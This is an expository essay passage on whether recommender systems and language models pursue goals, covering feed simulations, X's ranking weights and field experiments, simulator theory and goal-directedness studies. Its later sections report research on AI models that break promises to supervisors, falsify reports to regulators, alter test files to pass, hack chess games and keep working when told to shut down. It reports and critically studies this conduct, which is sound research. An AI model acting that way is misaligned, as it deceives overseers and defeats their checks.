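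In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) simulated up to 20,000 shoppers and retrained four recommenders after each of 15 rounds of choices to see whether feeds became narrower or more alike. This generally happened more with traditional recommenders than with generative ones, which produce a code for the next item piece by piece instead of scoring each item. Larger generative models also preserved more variety than smaller ones. As with the drifting forecaster, retraining on the results of earlier outputs can narrow feeds or make them more alike even if it never rewards a model for changing anyone.

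A recommender can increase polarisation among simulated users without learning. In *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks*, Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues (2026) had 100 simulated users discuss remote work while fixed rules suggested new connections or showed posts to more users. Final polarisation, measured as the variance of opinions on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.64 without a recommender and 0.05 to 0.12 higher with one. Part of the increase occurred because recommendations showed users more posts. When the researchers compared runs with equal numbers of views, the difference fell to between 0.04 and 0.08.

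Much of the polarisation in this simulation may come from how language models simulate people. After reading a post from the other side, simulated users moved further towards their own side in 27% to 40% of cases, depending on the language model. One model also tended to push opinions slightly up the scale and another slightly down. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) found that even the basic effect of recommenders on user activity depends on how users are simulated. Stronger interventions in simulated users' behaviour reduced or eliminated the differences between recommenders. A larger language model preserved more of the difference than a smaller one.

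### Who decides how readers respond

In all these simulations, researchers decided how users would react, either by writing a formula or by choosing and instructing a language model. Krueger and colleagues say that their news site changes its readers "by construction". Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which a long-term recommender would act on its incentive to change users' tastes. The simulations therefore can't show whether real feeds change people in these ways.

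Their rules even contradict each other. On Krueger and colleagues' site, people come to like what they see, so a recommender could make left-wing readers like left-wing articles more by showing them more of those articles. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, it would have to show them right-wing articles to get the same effect. A recommender that learned its strategy in one simulation would get worse results in the other.

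The finding about training doesn't depend on which rule is correct. In both worlds, training that could reward the later effects of a recommendation tended to produce systems that used whatever means of influence the researchers had provided. Whether this applies to a real company depends on whether any part of its training favours models for scores that their own earlier outputs helped to raise. Retraining a model every night to predict the previous day's clicks resembles the ordinary training that passed Krueger and colleagues' tests, whereas running several versions on separate groups of readers for months and keeping the best resembles their outer loop.

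Even a company that works in the second way might not end up with a recommender that pursues the incentive. The outer loop failed the simple tests most often with large populations, of up to 1,000 learners, and the researchers could compare those learners as often as they liked. A company can test far fewer versions on live readers, and its results are noisier. If readers' tastes barely respond to what they see, the versions that change readers will have almost no advantage when the company chooses which to keep. Only field experiments can measure how strongly real readers respond.

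## What studies of deployed recommenders show

The social network X, formerly Twitter, publishes much of the code that ranks posts in its "For You" feed. Outsiders can therefore check what this large recommender sorts by before asking whether it changes its users to get a better score.

### How X scores a post

When a user opens the feed, the software gathers recent posts from accounts the user follows and searches for others that might interest them. A neural network called Phoenix reads the user's past activity and estimates how likely the user is to take each of fifteen actions on each post, such as liking it, replying to it or reporting it. In its description of the code, X (2026) gives the formula that turns these estimates into a score:

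score = Σ weight × P(action).

X released the weights in August 2026, and *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like"; Antipov, 2026) lists them. Suppose Phoenix makes the following predictions about one user and two posts.

| Action | Weight | Chance for a calm post | Chance for an angry post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 4% | 2% |
| Reply | 5 | 0.2% | 1% |
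| Copy the link | 20 | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Tap "not interested" | −43.2 | 0.02% | 0.05% |

The calm post scores about 0.031. The angry one scores

0.5 × 0.02 + 5 × 0.01 + 20 × 0.0005 − 43.2 × 0.0005 ≈ 0.048,

so it goes first, although the user is only half as likely to like it. If Phoenix put the chance of "not interested" at 0.09% instead of 0.05%, the calm post would draw level.

X's recommender multiplies each weight by the predicted chance that this particular viewer will take the action. A report has a weight of −234 and a like has a weight of 0.5, but a report is on average over a thousand times less likely than a like. For a post with a 4% chance of a like, the like adds 0.02 to the score, while the risk of a report would typically subtract less than 0.01. Social Media Today described the weights as points per action, which implies that one report cancels 468 likes. X added a note the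 day after the release to correct this reading.

Other rules then adjust the order. The software lowers the scores of repeated posts by one author, multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75, and separates similar posts.

The weights in X's ranking algorithm change often. According to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, a reply in 2023 had the same weight as 27 retweets or 54 likes. By August 2026, it had the weight of ten likes. In December, a user named Mick examined the latest code in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* and put the weight of a like at 0.708 and that of "not interested" at −55.72. Mick also found labels for posts that fish for replies. According to X's description, predicted replies to those posts don't count, but Mick couldn't confirm that the company had switched this on.

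People at X choose these weights, so they are evidence of what the designers want. None of the published weights gives a post points for changing what a user will like next month. The closest is the 4 points for following the author, since a follow changes what the user sees later, but the formula counts only the follow.

### Where a longer horizon could enter

A company can choose a ranker because of what users did weeks later, even if the ranker predicts only immediate actions. Companies compare rankers in A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) note in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* that platforms use these tests to find versions that keep users coming back. This selection process is a real-world counterpart of the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' simulations.

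Some companies have also trained recommenders directly on later rewards. Engineers at Google reported in 2019 that they had used reinforcement learning for recommendations on YouTube, and engineers at the Chinese video app Kuaishou reported in 2023 that they had used it to make users return sooner. As in the simulations, a recommender trained this way can get more reward by changing the user.

How much a recommender can gain by changing a reader's taste depends on its training horizon, the period over which later behaviour counts towards the reward. In the earlier example, the angry stories need two weeks to change the reader's taste. Training that credits each recommendation with the next few hours of viewing would not favour them, while training that counts visits over three months could. We therefore can't infer much from the label "reinforcement learning" without knowing the horizon.

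### What engagement ranking selects

Milli and colleagues studied Twitter's ranker in February 2023. For each of 806 users, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

Tweets selected by the algorithm expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average algorithmic tweet was angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. Among political tweets, the difference was 0.75 standard deviations. The tweets the algorithm selected were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and they left readers feeling worse about their political opponents, by 0.17.

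Users rated the algorithm's tweets only slightly higher overall (0.06) when asked whether they wanted to see more like them, and they rated its political tweets lower (−0.18).

Milli and colleagues also took the same twenty or so tweets for each user and picked the ten that the user most wanted to see. This selection was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. Since both selections came from the same tweets, the difference must come from the criteria used to rank them. But hostility fell mainly because users saw fewer attacks on their own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common.

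*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) also varied the objective. Participants chose which values they wanted their feeds to promote, and a language model scored posts for those values. The resulting rankings were uncorrelated with those in their engagement-based feeds. Both studies make it hard to argue that an engagement ranker gives people what they would choose on reflection, but neither shows that the ranker has any aim beyond engagement.

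A later study of X suggests how angry posts get into the feed. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues collected the feeds of 715 American users in September and October 2024 and compared the posts with the users' answers to a survey about their values. Posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to reach the algorithmic feed than posts that matched them (Stanford HAI, *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You*, 2026).

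Replies seem to be the main reason X's algorithm promotes ragebait. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that users mostly liked and reposted things they agreed with, but often replied to things they didn't. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, yet appeared to have an outsized influence on the feed. The study was observational, so it can't rule out other explanations, such as a larger supply of posts that annoy Democrats.

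Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, largely confirmed the account of replies. Bier said that the company knew angry replies were bringing people more of the same, and that in July 2026 it had multiplied the weight on predicted replies by 15 for friends' posts. Bier said this cut rage-inducing posts by an order of magnitude, but gave no data, and other changes to the feed may have contributed. If Bier's account is right, the anger was a by-product of sorting by replies and didn't require anyone at X, or Phoenix, to want angry users. Someone who knew the formula could have used the design stance to predict the problem and the effect of the fix.

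### Do feeds change people?

The largest early test of whether social media feeds change their users' attitudes took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. Academics working with Meta moved consenting users to chronological feeds for about three months, and more than 20,000 people on each platform took part. IDDP's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary of the study, reports that users with chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes and polarisation didn't detectably change. Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* notes similar null results from Meta experiments that reduced reshared posts or posts from like-minded sources.

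*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants. The researchers built a site resembling YouTube, filled it with real videos, and gave some people politically slanted recommendations and others balanced ones. The slant had little effect on people's views about policy. Because the researchers chose the slant themselves, the experiments measured how people respond to such recommendations and could not show what YouTube's training rewards.

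An experiment on X complicates these reassuring results. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to use it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Some people switched feeds and others kept the one they already used, and 4,965 people completed the study.

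| Outcome | Turning the algorithm on | Turning it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policy and news | +0.12 | No detectable change |
| Partisanship and hostility to the other party | No detectable change | No detectable change |

The figures are in standard deviations. In concrete terms, 41% of those who switched to the algorithm viewed the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, negatively, compared with 33% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

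Gauthier and colleagues think turning the algorithm off did little because it had already changed whom people followed. People who switched to the algorithmic feed began following more conservative activists, whose posts would still appear with the algorithm off. The researchers found that these users' chronological feeds would contain 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

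That would also help explain the null results on Facebook and Instagram, where the algorithm had been the default. An experiment that turns a feed off measures whether its effects are reversible, so it could find no change even if the feed had a large effect years earlier. The asymmetry on X has another possible explanation. Only about a quarter of users were on the chronological feed at the start, and people who chose it may respond differently from everyone else.

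X's recommendations changed whom people followed, which changed the data available to the software later. This is good field evidence of auto-induced distributional shift. Stray and colleagues had found separate studies for each link in such a feedback loop, but here several links appear in the same group of users.

The experiment doesn't show that the algorithm was trying to make people conservative. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed (13,212 against 2,781), so conservative posts may have ranked higher because they drew engagement. Gauthier and colleagues also say that such effects can depend on the preferences of a platform's owner. Because the experiment only compared the two existing feeds, it can't establish whether the company wanted the political shift, selected for it through A/B tests, or produced it as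 a side effect without doing either.

### Effects too small to see

Null results over a few weeks are also weak evidence about incentives, because companies can select for effects that outside researchers can't detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two equal groups, a simple experiment needs about 15.7/d² people in each. For a difference of 0.1, that is

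15.7 / 0.1² ≈ 1,600 people,

which a university team can recruit. For a difference of 0.01, it is 157,000. A platform with hundreds of millions of users can run that test easily and keep the version with the slightly better retention.

If twenty successive versions of a recommender each moved users' tastes by 0.01 in the same direction, the total would be 0.2, more than the political shift on X. Nobody has shown that this happens. But a study that compares two feeds for a few weeks could miss a shift as small as 0.01, and the company might keep each new version without measuring tastes.

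### Russell's claim about predictability

Russell's claim that click-maximising software makes people more predictable is more specific than the claim that recommenders change people. Russell's claim is true of a deployed system only if users become easier to predict, the system gets more clicks as a result, and some part of the system's training or selection favoured it because of those extra clicks.

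Predictability and clicks don't always go together. Suppose a reader is interested in either football or politics each day, at random, and clicks on 10% of stories about that day's topic and 2% of stories about the other. Software that can't tell which day it is will get clicks on

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2% = 6%

of its stories. If the reader settles on football for good, the software can get 10%. Here Russell's reasoning works. But a reader who loses interest in everything and never clicks is even easier to predict, and is worth nothing to software that maximises clicks. Only a system scored purely on accuracy would gain from readers like that, so evidence that a feed makes people more predictable would still have to show that they became predictable *clickers*.

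The best support for the claim is indirect. The X experiment found that an algorithm can raise engagement and leave lasting changes in whom people follow. Companies can select for such changes through A/B tests on retention. In simulations, recommenders that could do better by changing their users often learned to do so. Users who reply to content that enrages them, and are then shown more of it, also look as though a recommender has made their behaviour easier to predict.

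However, none of these field studies measured whether users had become easier to predict. Extreme or partisan users are often assumed to be more predictable, but the algorithm on X changed neither partisanship nor hostility to the other party. A ranker can also gain a lot without changing anyone. The algorithm on X got more likes by choosing posts that were already popular, which fits zdgroff's argument that showing people what they will click on is far more profitable than changing them.

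An experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, which Milli and colleagues discuss, also counts somewhat against Russell's argument. Moving hostile political posts down in users' feeds did not reduce how much they liked and shared posts. Gauthier and colleagues add that this sort of re-ranking did affect how people felt about the other party. If making users more hostile produces few extra likes or shares, training a recommender to increase those actions is unlikely to favour it, although hostility might still lead to more replies, or to more visits months later.

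There is much better evidence for the weaker claim that a recommender sorting by engagement can change what people see and, at least on X in 2023, some of what they think, even if no one selected it for those effects. Russell's mechanism may operate somewhere, but the published studies don't establish it for any deployed system.

### Data that could settle it

Published code is of limited help. CSMaP complained that Twitter's 2023 release left out key parameters, the trained models' weights and the data. X's August 2026 release was much fuller and included the code that trains Phoenix, but the data it provided for outsiders to experiment on was synthetic. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* points out that platforms tend to change their formulas often, so any release soon goes out of date.

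The most useful missing record would be a company's A/B test history, showing the versions it tried, how long each test ran and which measure decided the winner. If no test lasted more than two weeks and no model was trained on outcomes more than a day after a recommendation, selection would have had little chance to favor systems that slowly changed users' tastes. If the company regularly chose winners by retention after three months, Russell's worry would deserve much more attention.

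Researchers could measure predictability directly by randomly assigning people to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for six months, then showing both groups the same posts and comparing how well one fixed model predicts their clicks. Both groups need to see the same posts because an algorithmic feed may contain posts whose clicks are easier to predict, even if its readers haven't changed. The researchers should also report how often each group clicks, so they don't mistake boredom for the effect Russell describes.

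To test whether a change in users' predictability reflects an aim, a company would have to vary the ranker's objective. It could give two rankers the same pool of posts each day, and train one to predict the next action and the other to predict whether users return over the next 90 days. Milli and colleagues held the pool fixed, but only for a single set of tweets. Gauthier and colleagues followed people for seven weeks but could not change what the algorithm optimised. If both rankers made their users equally predictable, the change would probably be a by-product of engagement ranking. If only the 90-day ranker did, the company could train a third version that is not rewarded for clicks gained by changing users' tastes, and see whether the effect disappears.

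## Goals in language models trained to predict text

People write most text because they want something. An advertiser wants a sale, and a tenant wants the boiler fixed. Novelists also give their characters goals. Text therefore contains much more evidence of goals than a record of clicks does. Recognising these goals helps predict what comes next, so training a system to predict text also trains it to keep track of goals.

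### Why predicting text means modelling goals

Suppose that in a story, a burglar hears police on the stairs and runs to the window. A model that has learned only which words often follow "runs to the" might give "window" a probability of 5%, while one that also tracks the burglar's wish to escape might give it 60%. The log loss on that word falls from −ln(0.05) ≈ 3.0 to −ln(0.6) ≈ 0.5.

To make this prediction, the model has to use the burglar's goal but doesn't have to share it. If the next paragraph follows a police officer, the model has to use the opposite goal to predict well. Sometimes the best prediction is that a character will fail. If a mother in a story is letting her young son win at chess, her most likely next move is a bad one, so a model that always wrote the strongest move would have a higher prediction loss.

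Researchers call a model that has had only this kind of training a base model.

### Simulators and their characters

*Simulators*, a 2022 essay by a writer known as janus, compares a base model to the laws of physics. The same laws govern a person walking to work and a stone rolling downhill, but the goal of getting to work belongs to the person, not the laws. Janus calls the trained model a simulator and the people and things in its text simulacra. One story can contain several characters with conflicting aims, and those characters disappear when the scene changes.

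Janus's "prediction orthogonality thesis" holds that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goals and any degree of skill, up to the limit of the model's own abilities. In many stories, an ambitious villain loses because of something they overlooked. A model that shared the villain's goal would leave out the mistake, but a model that predicts stories well includes it. Other predictions, such as the year in a timestamp, involve no agent.

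Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe chatbots in similar terms. Shanahan's later paper, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), notes that treating a model's behaviour as role play lets us use human terms for it "with a degree of impunity". If a chatbot writes that it is afraid of being switched off, we can say that the character is afraid and leave open whether anything else is afraid.

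Janus reports the writer Gwern's suggestion that people who use these models for long enough come to see an actor behind the characters that cares only about playing roles. Janus finds no evidence for such an actor. If a model valued predicting text correctly, we should expect it to steer conversations towards text that is easier to predict, to try to improve itself and to resist being shut down.

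Training doesn't reward a base model for trying to make later words easier to predict, because its outputs don't affect the text it receives. As Keshet explains, the model predicts each word from the real text before it, then receives the real word whatever it predicted. Similarly, a click predictor trained on a fixed record can't change its readers.

The loss also rewards uncertainty in a way that pursuing an outcome would not. Suppose that 70% of people who reach a certain point in a letter go on to apologise and 30% make an excuse. A model that predicts these proportions has an expected loss of

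0.7 × −ln(0.7) + 0.3 × −ln(0.3) ≈ 0.61.

A model that gives the apology a probability of 99% has an expected loss of about 1.39. An agent that wanted the letter to succeed would pick whichever option worked better, but the best predictor assigns some probability to both.

Dennett's design stance, with training treated as the designer, lets us predict that a base model will continue a text much as its human writers would have, while his intentional stance lets us predict what a character in the text will do next. As with the click predictor, ascribing a desire for accuracy to the model itself adds nothing to these predictions.

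One objection to the simulator view is that a character's actions can have real effects. If software lets a model send emails, a blackmailer in its text can threaten a real person. Janus cites the writer Veedrac, who argued that a model can act as a dangerous agent would without caring about the consequences. Someone trying to prevent such an email needs to know the character's goal, whether or not the model shares it.

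The view also depends on an argument that training produced a predictor, because Janus applies it only to models that have become predictors. Low loss can't establish that a model has become one, and Hubinger and colleagues gave a similar warning about trained networks in general. Calling a character a simulacrum also doesn't explain how the network produced it or why that character appeared instead of another.

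The distinction between character and system matters less when the character never changes. If a chatbot presents the same assistant with the same aims in every conversation, attributing those aims to the character or to the system will usually lead to the same predictions. Companies train chatbots to be this consistent.

### What training by reward changes

After a model has learned to predict text, companies usually train it further with reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer, a grader scores it, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be another model or a program that runs tests on code.

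In the letter example, suppose the grader gives 1 point for an apology and 0.6 for an excuse. A model that keeps to the human proportions scores an average of

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88,

while one that always apologises scores 1. Training by reward pushes the model towards always apologising, although 30% of people wouldn't. Its probabilities then no longer estimate what people would write.

The model's outputs now also affect its later inputs and its score. When a model takes fifty steps to repair a program and is scored at the end, training can reinforce an early step that looked useless but made a later one possible. A recommender trained on 100 days of clicks could learn to lead with unpopular angry stories in the same way. In the coding case, the horizon is the length of the task.

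Keshet argues that language models don't act for reasons because they only reproduce statistical patterns, and extends this argument to models that reason at length. But Keshet's account of training covers only the prediction stage. Reward training selects outputs for what they achieve, so we can't conclude that a model doesn't act for reasons just because it began as a predictor.

Training by reward could still produce a collection of habits instead of a goal. As with the program that reached red doors, a high score doesn't show what the model learned, so researchers have to test the trained model to find out.

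### Do models use the abilities they have?

If a model fails at a task, it may lack the ability or may not be using it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these explanations. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use available resources and abilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

(actual score − random score) / (score with full use of abilities − random score).

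In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower by choosing two blocks from a set of three to five, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. It can measure the blocks any number of times, but the measurements are noisy, with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. For an 8 cm block, averaging 16 measurements reduces the typical error from about 0.8 cm to about 0.2 cm.

To estimate what the model could achieve, the researchers first gave it the separate task of finding the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made the same errors and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. Suppose this builder's towers average 17.5 cm, random towers average 15 cm and the model's towers average 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is

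(16.5 − 15) / (17.5 − 15) = 0.6.

A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its measuring allows.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. They asked the models to arrange blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. Some versions of the task included distractions and actions that sometimes failed. Most models didn't make full use of their abilities. Most could estimate a height reasonably well when that was the whole task, but they often took too few measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score. Prompts urging the models to try harder helped only somewhat.

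These models are now old, and the researchers left out models that reason at length because those often invented the environment's replies, so the scores are weak evidence about current models. A low score is also hard to interpret. It may mean that a model isn't fully using its skills, as Everitt and colleagues suggest sometimes happens, or that it lacks a separate ability to combine them, which tests of the individual skills would miss.

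The prompt supplied the goal in every task, so a high score is evidence that a model reliably pursues goals people give it, but not that it brings a goal of its own to every task. That reliability makes the intentional stance useful for predicting the model's behavior.

### Maps, plans and rhymes

Looking inside a model can help distinguish a mistaken belief from a lack of effort. Even a model trained only to predict can form internal representations of a situation. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* cites a 2023 experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a model to predict moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the state of the board, which affected its predictions but doesn't show that it wanted either player to win.

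The same paper looks for a map inside GPT-OSS-20B, the model that moved through a grid towards a goal square. The researchers trained classifiers to read the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. The better classifier was correct about 70% of the time. It located the goal and the model's own position to within two squares on average, but was much less reliable about walls.

The researchers then found that, on average, 82.5% of the model's moves made sense on the map they had decoded. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, about 58% were right on the decoded map. One could therefore explain more than half of the model's errors by ascribing to it the goal of reaching the square and a mistaken belief about where things were.

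This is a promising way to apply the intentional stance, because some of the evidence for the belief comes from something other than the behaviour it is supposed to explain. But a wrong map will make some wrong moves look correct by chance. The real grid also predicted the moves slightly better overall, matching about 87% of them. That may be because the decoded maps were imprecise copies of whatever information the model was using.

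The researchers also tried to read the model's next ten moves from its activity before it made the first one. Their decoder predicted the first move correctly 66% of the time using activity from after the model had reasoned, and 42% using activity from before. With the activity from before reasoning, it predicted all of the first five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. But random guessing is easy to beat because routes often continue in a straight line, so a decoder could predict five moves to the right from a state that encoded only the next move.

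A clearer case of planning comes from poetry. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Internal states associated with "rabbit" became active before the model wrote any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed those states, the model ended the line with "habit" instead.

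An internal state that stands for a future word and steers a line towards it is a represented goal, although a very short-range one. We would expect a good predictor of human verse to have such a state, because poets often choose a rhyme before they write the line that leads to it, so the experiment fits the simulator view. Claude 3.5 Haiku had also been trained on more than prediction, so the result can't show whether prediction alone produced the plan.

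### Siding with the grader

Training by reward could teach a model to do what its developers intended or to do whatever its grader rewards. Both lead to the same behaviour when the grader rewards what the developers intended, so researchers need cases in which they differ to tell which one a model has learned. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) created such cases in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models had learned about their graders.

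Telling a model in a prompt what the grader prefers doesn't work well. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote its code in the users' preferred style. The researchers instead trained copies of each model on thousands of invented documents, including news articles, company memos and academic papers. One copy's documents stated that OpenAI's automatic grader preferred single quotation marks in code while users preferred double ones, and another copy's documents stated the reverse. The documents described only what people and graders preferred, so that the models would have no examples of behaviour to imitate.

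If both copies use the grader's style, the model is following the grader's preferences. An earlier version of the test failed because it gave models documents about only one party's preferences, and the models inferred that everyone else shared them.

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on three models that they had trained to please the grader, OpenAI's leadership and users respectively. It correctly identified whom the first two favoured. It did less well with the third, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to the underlying model, which already favoured the grader. Still, the result suggests that the method is better at showing how a model has changed than at showing whom it favours overall.

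They then tested four stages of a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run focused on ability and included no safety training. For each stage, they trained 36 copies and gave them 14 sets of coding tasks, using harmless choices of style. As the run went on, the models sided increasingly with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, fictional EU laws about code. Their preferences among the other three changed much less. The shift toward the grader was clear in some sets of tasks and uncertain in others.

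In another experiment, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, although it couldn't finish its task without one. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse. The models broke their promise at these rates:

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
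| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

At the early stage, the odds of a broken promise were about twice as high when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing. At the late stage, they were about 68 times as high. A second test, in which models could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern.

This resembles the outcome devaluation experiments on rats. A model with a fixed habit of breaking promises would break them regardless of what the documents said about the grader. The late model kept its promise 91% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded honesty, even though they also said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished.

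Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks. These models had learned to pass tests by altering the test files. The one based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The one based on Kimi K2.5 shifted by an average of 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

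The o3 results come from one training run and from stages that OpenAI didn't release as products. Later stages might also be better at recalling or using the documents, which could explain the results. The researchers examined this explanation and others and found none adequate. Preferences in pairings without the grader changed little, which supports their conclusion, because better recall should have strengthened those preferences too.

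The late model's exact goal is harder to identify. It might seek the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, and the researchers say their measure doesn't distinguish between the two. It might also have learned a simpler rule, "meet the standard that decides the score", without representing any future reward. Any of the three would produce the rates in the table.

Some evidence from inside models suggests that their goal-like behaviour is more than a habit. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic's researchers found internal representations in Claude Fable 5 that distinguished environments where cheating was easier from those where it was harder, and that this distinction grew during training. When the researchers steered the model against its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. The representation therefore affected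 what the model did, which a classifier can't establish just by reading a map from a model's activity.

### Lessons from talking apes

Past overconfidence about animal minds is a reason for caution in attributing goals to language models. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people didn't intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. One chimpanzee, Washoe, learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Enthusiasm faded after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. The trainers had unconsciously prompted Nim's signs, and his longest "sentence" used 16 signs to beg for an orange.

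Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, see similar weaknesses in many scheming studies: reliance on anecdotes, missing controls, unclear theories, and describing models as having beliefs and desires without justification. People often repeat a story in which GPT-4 tricked a worker on the website TaskRabbit into solving a test meant to keep out bots. They often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model.

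In another study, researchers instructed models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions and presented the results as a warning that models might hide their abilities, but the models may just have been following instructions. Summerfield and colleagues also discuss experiments in which researchers tell a model both to finish its work and to shut itself down. A model that sometimes keeps working may seem to be resisting shutdown, but the same wavering would not cause alarm if the conflicting instructions were about which dessert to recommend.

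They compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without wanting to hurt anyone offstage. Like janus, they think we can learn little from a character's goals about the performer or what it will do in a different scene.

Summerfield and colleagues accept some of the evidence for scheming and don't claim that it is impossible. They agree that o3 tried to hack chess games, because it attempted to rewrite the board in 74% of them. But they object that the study also counted unexpected moves as hacks, when the model might just have been playing badly.

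The experiments by Højmark and colleagues answer several of these criticisms. They compare opposite conditions, count the results and include a harmless topic, quotation marks. The researchers acknowledge that the published transcripts of models reasoning about graders are cherry-picked, but the main results don't depend on them.

The objection based on the actor analogy is harder to answer, because the invented documents might have led the models to play AI systems eager to please a grader. But models at the early and late stages responded very differently to the same documents. If both were playing a part, the extra training changed the part. That change matters to someone deciding whether to let the late model work unsupervised, even if the goal belongs to a character the model is playing.

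### When beliefs and goals are both unknown

Someone taking the intentional stance predicts actions from beliefs and desires, but can also infer beliefs from desires and actions. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that we often know only a language model's behaviour.

As Ngo noted, the intentional stance works only if we already know which goals are likely. Low training loss is an obvious candidate for a language model's goal, but Smith and colleagues compare it to genetic fitness, which animals don't need to think about. Models' beliefs also vary with the prompt much more than people's do. When a model only converses, it takes no other actions that could show which of two contradictory statements it believes.

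One of their examples uses a prompt from an existing honesty test. It casts a model as a secret service agent who knows about a security breach and has to report to the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also described its own straight posture and unflinching gaze, as if it were writing a novel. The false answer fits at least three explanations:

- The model wants to deceive the president and believes that the president is there.
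- It wants to write a good scene and believes that the president is fictional.
- It wants to follow the prompt and has no settled belief about the president.

Smith and colleagues tried to separate role play from belief by telling models to stop role-playing and describe themselves. After prompts from the honesty test, this almost always made the model give its real identity. But when a prompt had told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it was very difficult to make Gemini stop claiming to be Qwen. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. Smith and colleagues conclude that some prompts may change what a model believes about itself, in which case its false statement isn't a lie.

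This is a practical version of the problem that McGregor and colleagues proved in general, that an observer can keep attributing almost any goal to a system by adjusting the beliefs attributed to it. Even so, Smith and colleagues use the intentional stance themselves. For example, a programmer might say that Gemini is confused because it thinks a project uses one tool for managing software packages when it uses another. This description suggests naming the right tool in the prompt. It is useful because the programmer supplied the goal and so already knows what it is.

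Højmark and colleagues simplify the problem in a similar way. They try to control a model's belief by choosing the documents it is trained on, then watch its behaviour and infer its goal. Smith and colleagues had warned that such training sometimes fails to implant a belief, especially an implausible one, and that checking whether it has worked raises the same difficulties. Such a failure could explain a result of no difference, but it would be hard to explain why opposite documents moved the rate of broken promises from 9% to 87% if they had no effect on beliefs.

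Another reply, from Dennett, is that the stance doesn't have to identify a single true set of beliefs and desires. "It wants the grader's approval" and "it tries to meet the scoring standard" may be equally good descriptions of a model during coding tasks. They lead to different predictions if the model gets a chance to tamper with the grader, because tampering would gain approval without meeting the standard.

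Smith and colleagues also see some promise in studying agents that use tools, because an agent's actions can contradict what it writes. A model that writes that it will not edit a file and then edits it provides better evidence than one that only gives inconsistent answers. But even this could be a trained reflex, so researchers still have to vary the situation.

### What the evidence supports for each kind of model

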